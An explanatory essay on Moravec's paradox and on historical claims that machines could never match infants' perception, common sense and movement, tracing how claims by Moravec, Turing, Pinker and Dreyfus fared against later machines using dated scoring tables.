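# Claims that machines cannot do what infants do, and how they have fared

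## What is the argument that machines cannot do what infants do?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Researchers now call this observation Moravec's paradox. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Moravec's sentence and lists the opposite belief, that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for computers, among the fallacies of AI research.

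Others wrote about the gap before Moravec. Since the 1960s, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have argued that seeing, common sense and the skilled use of a body would stay beyond machines. In 1965, for example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus listed things computers could not do. Some attached dates to their claims, and they differed on whether they meant every possible machine or only the programs of their day.

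Long multiplication and finding a cat in a photograph show the two sides of the paradox. People take years of school to learn long multiplication and still make mistakes, while the cheapest calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers at once. A small child can point to the cat without trying, but a computer receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, each giving the shade or colour of one point, and a good picture needs about a million of them, as Moravec explained in *Robots That Rove* (1984). None of the numbers is labelled "cat". The same animal in shadow, or half behind a chair, produces a quite different set of numbers, and the program has to find what the sets have in common.

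Around 1965, the first programs that joined a camera to a mechanical arm could sometimes, with luck, find and grab a bright block on a dark tabletop. Other programs of the period were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that the comparison was a shock, because the best robot programs took hours to pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. The Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying vehicle that Moravec worked on in the 1970s, computed for about fifteen minutes before each metre of travel and needed five hours to cross a large room. By 1991, two desk-sized machines from Carnegie Mellon University played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but somebody had to type in the moves, and a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces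 was still complicated and unreliable.

### Why seeing was harder than chess

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection kept whatever improved those skills, so large parts of the human brain are well organised for them. Skills that old take no conscious effort, and since everyone has them, nobody counts them as an achievement. Abstract reasoning is less than a hundred thousand years old on Moravec's estimate, so selection has had little time to improve it. People do it slowly and rather badly, which is why it feels hard. A machine therefore has to meet a lower standard to match people at chess than to match them at seeing.

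According to the 1984 essay, the senses and muscle control had a billion years to develop, common-sense reasoning about a million, and deep thinking, which Moravec called "little more than a parlor trick", a few thousand. The essay also compared the brain with an average computer of the day, which could add a million large numbers a second. About a thousand neurons, one hundred-millionth of the brain's total, could add a thousand numbers a second if they were rewired as an efficient adder, so a whole brain rewired that way would be a hundred thousand times faster than the computer. On this view, people see well but add poorly because evolution arranged a great deal of the brain for seeing and almost none of it for sums.

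The evolutionary explanation came after the observation it was meant to explain. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec observed that the hardest tasks to automate were "those that humans do most naturally", such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In 1991 he described the evolutionary account of this as "not hard to rationalize". The account fits what machines could and could not do up to about 1990, but later critics have doubted that it predicts anything.

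Marvin Minsky of MIT reached a similar view by trying to build a child's skill into a machine. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert set out to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a robot that could stack toy blocks. It took several years and hundreds of small programs. One difficulty was stopping the robot from taking blocks that were already part of its own tower. This is common sense to a person, but Minsky wrote that nobody knows exactly how people do it, in a passage of *The Society of Mind* (1986) headed *Easy Things Are Hard*. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". One reason the book gives is that people learn such skills too early to remember learning them, and by adulthood the skills seem always to have been there. Minsky therefore warned against trusting offhand judgements about which human abilities are simple and which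 need complicated machinery.

### The date Moravec gave

Moravec was not a sceptic, although the words "or impossible" can make him sound like one. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled that *Mind Children* had predicted humanlike performance in ten-thousand-dollar personal computers forty years after the book. That means about 2028. A later retrospective, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), gives the book's date for the necessary hardware as "about 2020 or 2030".

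The reasoning starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it better than almost any other part of the nervous system. It detects edges and motion. Computer vision programs do the same job, so one can count the instructions they need. In the version that Moravec published in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a program uses about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image, and the retina handles a million points ten times a second:

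100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. (The 1988 book had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and reached 10 trillion.) Moravec then projected the historical fall in the price of computing forward to estimate when a cheap machine would reach that speed.

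Moravec used the same arithmetic to explain the slow progress in vision. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers' computers stayed near one million instructions per second, because falling prices led to more and cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. By his estimate, that is a thousandth of the computing power of one retina.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec checked it against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess-playing power equal to about a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because there is no independent evidence for that fraction.

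John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory and Moravec's adviser, agreed with Moravec that machines would reach human-level vision, but he did not think the right programs would necessarily follow once the hardware existed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and he suspected that existing computers would do if somebody programmed them well enough.

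Moravec repeatedly pushed back his predicted date for human equivalence in machines. In 1978 he thought a crash programme might achieve it in ten years. He estimated twenty years in 1984, forty in 1988, and forty again in 1998, though the last estimate was for a machine costing a thousand dollars. The household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared ten years later. He suspected that his schedule was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

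### Turing on "you will never make one do X"

The claim that machines will never have some particular ability is older than the field of artificial intelligence, and so is the best-known answer to it. In the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thinking, Turing (1950) grouped such claims under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The objector accepts what machines have done so far but says that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

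Turing wrote that people usually offer no support for these statements, and he guessed that most of them rest on induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly, made for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations people had noticed to the very small storage capacity of the machines they had seen, and machines with more storage were coming.

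This explains where the belief comes from, but it does not show that any particular X is possible, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He also noticed that describing how a machine might do X seldom persuades the objector, who considers any mechanical method "really rather base".

### What exactly machines were supposed to lack

Writers on the paradox often fail to distinguish perception, common sense and embodied judgement. Perception means identifying objects and events from raw sight and sound, such as finding the cat. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly everyone has and rarely states. Moravec's example of its absence was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Embodied judgement is said to depend on having a body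 and acting in a physical and social world. It includes judging when a height is dangerous, how hard to throw a stone and whether an animal is a threat. A machine could have any one of these abilities without the others. For example, a program that names every object in a kitchen may be unable to predict what happens when a cup slides off the counter, and a program that can describe the fall may be unable to catch the cup.

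The claims differ in strength as well:

- An in-principle claim is that no machine, or no digital computer, can ever do the thing. "You will never be able to make one to do X" is the pure form.
- A method claim is that one kind of system cannot do it. Turing made one himself in the late 1940s, when he doubted that a machine without a body could learn languages. That activity seemed to him, as Proudfoot reports in *Child machines*, to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".
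- A timing claim is that nobody will do it before some date. In 1998, according to Moravec, many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and offered "a few centuries" instead.

Claims that machines cannot do something even in principle are the hardest to support. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky pointed to the usual mistake, which is to conclude that a task is impossible for a machine because one finds it hard to imagine a machine doing it.

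A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as Minsky's example, "if you're on the wrong side of a door, go through it". A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure shows it examples and gradually changes the strengths until its outputs improve, so nobody writes its rules. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, an essay of about 1990, Minsky wrote that networks learned a bit but showed few signs of becoming smart, while rule-based systems were shrewd from the start but had no common sense.

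A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It learns languages without having a body. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that machines and people can take the same test.

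Claims about a method can become outdated quickly when the method is improving. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) cites Moravec's paradox to explain why Google's model Gemini did impressive intellectual work but missed obvious things about the physical world. The conversation with Gemini took place on 29 April, and when the researchers tried the same scenarios again in early May, it had improved.

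### Why it matters who can do what

Oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does, and it works best where the person notices something the machine has missed. One of Moravec's imagined robots is told to go through the third door along a corridor. It fails to recognise the second door, which has posters on it, so it miscounts and goes through the fourth door into a stairwell. Any adult watching would see the mistake and shout a warning. Relying on people to check AI systems assumes there are enough cases like this, where people can use ordinary abilities to catch a capable machine's mistakes.

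Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a flood rising over it. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 the flood had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. If he had the order right, people should plan to supervise machines with their eyes and common sense long after they can no longer follow the machines' reasoning, but if he had it wrong, they may be relying on an advantage they have already lost.

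Another reason to check the claims against what machines went on to do is that people want them to be true. Turing thought we like to believe that man is necessarily superior to the rest of creation, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". He expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking most.

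## How can a claim that machines cannot do something be scored?

People who want a claim about machines to be true can usually find a machine that fails, and people who want it to be false can usually find one that succeeds. It helps to settle the rules before looking at the machines. A fair score takes five steps:

1. Quote the claim from the original text and date it to the year it first appeared.
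2. Name its kind: an in-principle claim, a method claim or a timing claim.
3. Write down what a machine would have to do to refute it.
4. Find the year in which machines reached each of three levels: first demonstration, reliable performance and ordinary use.
5. Mark the claim as refuted, as having held, or as open.

A first demonstration is the first public case of a machine doing the task at all. Reliable performance means the machine succeeds about as often as humans do on cases it has not seen. Ordinary use means the machine does the task routinely outside the laboratory, without a person standing by.

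The wording of a claim determines which level of success would refute it. One demonstration is enough to refute "no machine can do this". A claim that machines will not match a child is refuted only when they perform reliably, and a claim about jobs only when machines are in ordinary use. A claim about a particular method is refuted only if that method succeeds. If somebody says that hand-written rules will never find the cat in a photograph, a neural network that finds it does not refute the claim. A claim that no machine will do something before a certain date has held if the date passes and none has done it. Any other claim that has not been refuted is still open, however old it is.

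Ordinary use does not always come last, because people can make a task easier instead of making the machine better. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon distinguished these two approaches in 1960, and *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) illustrates them with the crossing of America. The early explorers walked, so they could cross whatever ground they met. A steam locomotive crosses the same country much faster, but only after a company has laid the track. A factory robot that lifts parts from a fixed position also relies on prepared surroundings, so its years of service do not show that a machine can pick up whatever happens to be on a table.

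### Finding the testable part of an argument

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including statements that something is impossible. They sort predictions into four types. Timelines give dates for milestones, scenarios state what will follow if some condition holds, and plans state that a course of action will succeed. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers problems with an approach to AI, including impossibility, so it includes both in-principle claims and method claims.

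They also sort predictions by what supports them: causal models, extrapolated trends, comparison with similar past cases, philosophical argument, and the judgement of experts or non-experts. Moravec's date for humanlike machines rests mainly on a trend, the falling price of computing. In-principle claims usually rest on philosophical argument, and many of them contain no obvious prediction.

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that the machine's own rules cannot prove. His argument puts no limit on how well a machine might perform, so no performance could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, which experience can test.

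They do the same with John Searle's Chinese room (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions that let him give correct answers in Chinese without knowing the language. He concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Because he grants that a program could match human behaviour, his argument cannot be scored, but the intuitions behind it suggest predictions. One is that programs which shuffle labelled symbols by rule would not succeed, and the field did move away from them. Another is that a team building an AI from brain-like parts would do better than a team writing an ordinary program. It was too early to judge this in 2014, and the answer is still unclear. Language models run on ordinary digital chips, but their networks are loosely modelled on neurons, and nobody decided beforehand whether that would count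 as brain-like.

A scorer who extracts a falsifiable version of a claim may pick one that is easy to refute. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version before testing it. They also disregard what authors later said they had meant, because people tend to misremember their own failed predictions as correct.

### How overconfident were the predictors?

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, was planned for ten men over two months. In their proposal, the organisers expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including using language and forming concepts. They were among the people best qualified to judge, and Armstrong and colleagues think their plan would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. It was badly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, did much better, though he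 too was overconfident. A reader of the online version, *AI prediction case study 1*, replied that the proposal was a project estimate, and that comparing it with other ambitious research projects would have shown from the start that it was unlikely to succeed.

The 2014 paper also states that the Dartmouth tasks remained undone "even today". Machines have since learned to use language and to solve problems then reserved for people, so both a claim and its score need a date.

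The researchers came closer to a measurement with predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They split the many predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged these in random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions and counted 102 of 108 as correct. The researchers considered 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to have predictions scored by someone other than the person who made them.

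Armstrong and colleagues judged all the predictors in their five case studies to be overconfident. Five cases chosen for their fame cannot show how common overconfidence is, but the paper also draws on 95 predictions, published between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The researchers attribute these results to a lack of feedback, arguing that experts judge well when they get it quickly and that people who forecast human-level AI get almost none.

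These figures also have a weakness. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined 65 individual forecasts from the same collecting effort. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews, so collectors with different contacts might have found quite different dates.

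### A worked example: Pinker's four-year-old

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He wrote that when a four-year-old recognises a face, lifts a pencil, walks across a room or answers a question, the child solves some of the hardest engineering problems ever conceived.

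Pinker's passage implies that the machines of 1994 could not do these four things as a child does, so machines should be scored on reliable performance. He did not call any of the four impossible for machines, and he gave no date for them. His examples help settle what should count. He dismissed the robots in car commercials because welding and spray-painting did not require them to see, hold or place anything. He also supplied test questions, such as whether zebras wear underwear and whether Susan's head goes with her when she goes to the store.

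| Ability | First demonstration | Reliable performance | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face | 1973 | 2014 | 2017 |
| Lifting a pencil | about 1965 (a block) | late 2010s, for single light objects | about 2020, in warehouses |
| Crossing a room on wheels | about 1970 | late 1990s | 2002 |
| Walking across a room on two legs | 1973 | early 2020s, on level floors | about 2024, in a few warehouses |
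| Answering a question | 1961 | 2022 | 2022 |

In 1973, Takeo Kanade of Kyoto University had a computer match photographs of faces from a small group of people. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace system correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person 97.35% of the time, compared with about 97.5% for people on the same test. In 2017, Apple began selling phones that unlock by recognizing their owner's face.

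Early robot arms lifted blocks. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* describes an MIT system that had an arm with a shoulder and three elbows, and cameras that a computer could point at any part of the scene it needed. By the late 2010s, robots that had learned to grasp could take most unfamiliar small objects out of a bin, often with a suction cup instead of fingers. Harder handwork, such as folding laundry, took longer. Experts had forecast that machines would fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares such forecasts with events, lists this as not yet achieved.

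**Rooms.** The wheeled robot Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute, was moving between rooms by about 1970. Wheeled robots guided museum visitors in the late 1990s, and robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002. Pinker's claim, however, was about walking. A Japanese robot, WABOT-1, took slow steps on two legs in 1973, and Honda had its walking robot ASIMO by the time *Digital People* was published in 2004, but two-legged robots did not do ordinary work until the early 2020s.

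In 1961, a program called BASEBALL answered typed English questions about one season's games. According to Asterisk, machines became better than an expert at answering easily searchable factual questions in 2022, one year later than experts had forecast. Pinker's zebra question tests something else, because nobody needs to look up the answer, but the language models released to the public at the end of 2022 could answer that sort of question too.

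Machines had demonstrated all four abilities before Pinker wrote, but none reliably in his sense, so his description of 1994 was right. They reached the middle level in all four roughly twenty to thirty years later. The dates for lifting and walking are the least certain, because no standard test compares robots with four-year-olds at either.

Pinker gave a time frame for one forecast about work. He wrote that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were in danger of being replaced by machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". This is a claim about timing, and it should be scored by what machines do in ordinary use. "Decades" means at least two, so the claim would have failed if machines had replaced most gardeners, most receptionists or most cooks before 2014. They had not, so the claim held. But machines had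 not replaced stock analysts or parole boards by then either, so the result gives little support to Pinker's contrast between the two groups.

### Why some claims win or lose unfairly

Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-passenger plane that nobody would ever build a bigger one. A single larger plane refutes that prediction, but no number of years without one can confirm it. A prediction that something will "eventually" happen has the opposite problem, because it can be confirmed but never refuted by waiting. Muehlhauser describes a 1961 panel discussion at which Minsky was ready to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

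Forecasts of the form "no earlier than" are easier to check, but they are correct whenever nothing happens. The roboticist Rodney Brooks publishes dated forecasts of this kind and scores them himself. According to the table, someone who predicted in 1994 that none of Pinker's four abilities would be reliable within ten years would have been right about all four, even without knowing anything about robotics. Someone who predicted the same in 2014 about the three remaining abilities would have been wrong about all three. A good record therefore means little until one compares it with the record of a person who always answers "not yet".

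A vague target makes a claim hard to score, whether the claim is that machines will reach it or that they cannot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggests that most past forecasts did badly because they were about machine intelligence in general, whereas a forecast about chess could use a widely accepted measure of playing strength. Careful wording helps. Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned forecasts in 2019 on 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and some of the others were not yet due.

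Selection bias is harder to correct for. People repeat confident claims that failed spectacularly and forget dull ones that came true, so a collection of famous claims will make both sceptics and enthusiasts look worse than they were. Successful bets also attract attention. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews names several people who staked their careers on AI when he thought it a poor bet, and who turned out to be right. We can't tell from such a list what share of comparable bets succeeded. The blog Cold Takes describes a wide search for systematic track records of futurists, which mainly found that they are hard to judge.

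Some famous claims may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. The same article described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office. According to Muehlhauser, a researcher who had spent time with the reporter recalled that the team never demonstrated anything to him, and a later historian wrote that Shakey could barely manage straight corridors.

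Tests can favour either side too. Pinker offered his zebra question as a way to stump a machine, and it did. But a test made up of questions that current machines get wrong is bound to give them a low score, and the next machines will probably do better on it even if they are no closer to people overall. A test measures how far machines are from human ability only if people take it too and its questions were not chosen because machines got them wrong.

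The Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that pass as human in conversation, had the reverse problem. According to Pinker, the organisers forbade judges to use "trickery or guile", which ruled out questions about zebras, and let each programmer choose the topic. The winner chose "whimsical conversation", where a nonsensical reply can pass as a joke. About half the judges thought the program was a person. Under the scoring rules, this result is at most a first demonstration of something much narrower than conversation.

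Critics who raise their standard after a machine has met it are sometimes learning from the result, though they are often accused of moving the bar. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, and they learned from chess programs that it would not. It is fair to score the old claim by its original standard and record the new demand as a separate claim with its own date.

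### Simon's twenty years

The best-known error in the other direction is Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, the year of Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, and *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) dates it to 1956. The deadline was therefore 1976, 1980 or 1985, depending on the source. The forecast failed on all three dates, because a single job that machines could not do would refute it, and in 1985 there were still many, including Pinker's examples of gardening and cooking.

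Simon was more careful in the rest of the paragraph. He distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for, which depends on comparative advantage, meaning what people and machines each do relatively best. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he reasoned, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings and in work that depends on meeting others face to face.

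In another essay of 1960, which Langlois quotes, Simon wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from duplicating the brain's problem-solving, which he expected to take about a decade. That date was badly wrong, but he put problem-solving before perception and movement twenty-eight years before Moravec did. Langlois thinks the essay's account of how people and machines would divide the work has held up remarkably well. Simon judged his own record generously, saying in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until forty years later.

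Not everyone in the field agreed with Simon. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Half a century later, experts typically erred by predicting progress too late rather than too early. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. For instance, they had forecast that machines would write Python code for standard sorting algorithms in 2026, but Asterisk reports that machines did so in 2021.

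## How did Dreyfus's 1965 list of what computers cannot do turn out?

Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most detailed early account of what computers could not do, which opens with Simon's forecasts of 1957. He taught philosophy at MIT, where students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), his brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which hired Hubert to assess the AI work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell objected to the report, but RAND published it anyway.

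In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) asked how far a digital computer could be programmed to do the simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. A digital computer stores information as separate symbols, in practice ones and zeros, and changes them in definite steps. In game playing, problem solving and translation, Dreyfus found that quick success on easy cases was followed by bold claims and then a stall. Work on pattern recognition had started late and soon stalled. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. A chess program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus thought that people avoid the difficulties that stopped these programs because people handle information in three ways that programs do not.

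### The three human abilities

One item on Dreyfus's list was fringe consciousness, the awareness of things one is not attending to. People may notice a clock's ticking only when it stops. Similarly, a chess player sees that a rook is undefended before working through any moves, because the rest of the board affects how the area around the rook looks. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in". Programs could do only the step-by-step checking that comes after it, which he called "counting out".

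His example from outside chess is betting on a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and Dreyfus granted that a machine using only these facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and sometimes such a fact decides the race. A machine could never finish checking every fact of this kind, and if it ignored them, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, who keeps them at the edge of awareness until one matters.

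People can also tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic by concentrating on the rules that made large changes to a formula. Before the program ran, they had sorted the twelve rules themselves, eight as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the intelligent part. He said a second program written to do the sorting would need a way to tell what matters, which would take a third program, and so on without end.

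The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, but neither needs an exact distance. Dreyfus thought a computer would need one, and he used the word "danger" in chess to show the problem with requiring exact definitions. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative, and whether a capture allows a forced mate. Some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger, so a full definition is circular. A human player avoids this problem by making the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

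### Papert's reply

Minsky's collaborator Seymour Papert thought these arguments were bad. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with a "superhuman human". Real bettors don't know about the goldenrod either, and any of them will sometimes do worse than someone else. Later events support Papert here. From the 1980s the gambler Bill Benter won a fortune on Hong Kong races with a computer model that left out almost everything Dreyfus had in mind. However, the model combined its own estimates with the public betting odds, which reflected some of what people had noticed about the horses.

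Papert answered the circle with school algebra:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither number can be found without the other, yet x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also write definitions that refer to themselves. The factorial of a number n, written n!, is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This definition works because each step uses a smaller number and the last step gives a plain answer, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. A chess program can treat danger similarly, by checking what would be in danger after the capture and stopping after a few moves. Papert called Dreyfus's mistake the "unthinkable fallacy" because Dreyfus declared that there was no procedure when he could not think of one.

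Papert also checked Dreyfus's claim about checkers. Dreyfus had put it among the games that computers could manage, partly because a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a checkers position. Looking twenty moves ahead would then mean examining 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion, sequences, which would take a machine some 2,500 years at a million sequences per second. Checkers programs therefore had to be selective too, and checkers differed from chess only in degree.

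While one of Dreyfus's later articles was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He replied that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction, which is a fair reading of that sentence. But this reply doesn't defend his argument about danger, which was meant to show a limit in principle.

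Papert thought that intelligence comes from knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be very large, and small early failures proved little. He was right about size, but he was just as scornful of "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Modern neural networks start with random connection strengths and organise themselves in training, so the approach he dismissed is close to the one that later worked.

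### The four areas

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and summarised them in a table. The version below adds his verdicts from the text in the last row. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts down a search. An area of mathematics is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle every statement in it.

| | Associationistic | Non-formal | Simple formal | Complex formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
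| Meaning and context | Irrelevant | Essential, but not explicit | Meanings explicit and independent of context | The same in principle; in practice each part depends on the others |
| How people learn it | Repetition | Clear examples | Rules (except checkers) | Rules and practice |
| Games | Memory games, such as naming countries by their first letter | Riddles | Nim, checkers | Chess, go |
| Problems | Mazes, by trial and error | Ill-structured problems, by insight | Simple combination problems; theorems in decidable mathematics | Complex combination problems; theorems in undecidable mathematics |
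| Language | Word-by-word translation | Translating natural language | None listed | None listed |
| Patterns | Rigid patterns, by conditioned response | Varied and distorted patterns | Simple rigid patterns, such as a typed page | Complex patterns in noise |
| Kind of program | Decision tree, list search | None | Fixed procedure, or a search of limited growth | Search cut down by heuristics |
| Verdict for digital computers | Programmable | "Totally intractable" | Programmable | Programmable only to a small extent |

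Dreyfus claimed that digital computers cannot, even in principle, handle the non-formal area, so a single demonstration refutes that claim. Refuting his claim about the complex formal area takes reliable performance, because that claim is about degree.

### How each item turned out

| Item | First demonstration | Reliable performance | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles | 2011 | about 2023 | about 2023 |
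| Ill-structured problems | about 2023 | about 2025, in software | about 2026, in software |
| Translating natural language | about 1990 | early 2020s, between major languages | 2006 |
| Varied and distorted patterns (faces) | 1973 | 2014 | 2017 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1967 (amateur), 1997 (champion) | late 1970s |
| Go | 1968 | about 2010 (strong amateur), 2016 (champion) | 1980s, at a weak level |
| Theorems in undecidable mathematics | about 1960 | 2025 | 2026 |

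**Riddles.** In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues often depend on puns and double meanings. Language models now routinely answer riddles. Solving old ones is weak evidence of ability, because a model has probably read the answers, but models from about 2023 could also solve many that people had just made up.

**Ill-structured problems.** Brey's example is a driver who has locked the keys in the car at a supermarket. The goal is unclear because the driver may want the keys, the car or just a quick way home. Nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand, which might include a friend with a spare set or a loose window. A language model can sort through such options and ask which ones matter, but it would need hands to fish the keys out with a wire hanger. In software, models now also carry out the solution. Given a vague complaint that a program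 misbehaves, they find which of thousands of files are relevant and repair the fault.

**Translation.** Dreyfus put word-by-word translation, which already existed, in the associationistic area. He put translation that uses context in the non-formal area, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had also called it unattainable. Around 1990, IBM researchers built a system that used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to learn how to choose words in context. Google offered free translation online from 2006, but the results were not as good as a competent person's until much later.

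**Patterns.** Dreyfus thought that recognising faces took all three human abilities at once. The table uses the dates already given for faces, and computers came to recognise other kinds of image later in the same decade.

**Chess and go.** Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted the claim about chess. Brey argued in Dreyfus's defense that chess can be made to resemble a finite, formal search, while medicine and economics cannot. That may limit what we can conclude from the result, but chess was on the list, and Dreyfus had written that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot". In 2016, AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol by combining search with neural networks that judged positions, a fair mechanical counterpart to zeroing in and counting out.

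**Theorem proving.** Programs were proving simple theorems of this kind by about 1960. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the world's best school students. By 2026, mathematicians were routinely using AI to help prove new theorems.

Machines have therefore proved Dreyfus wrong on all seven items, though several took more than half a century. As late as 2001, Brey wrote that no program understood natural language well, interpreted the meaning of images or solved creative problems, and that Dreyfus had been right "in many respects". A smaller claim failed much sooner. Dreyfus had written that a machine shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, would perceive them as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs made the same error as people.

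### "Not by rules" and "not by computer"

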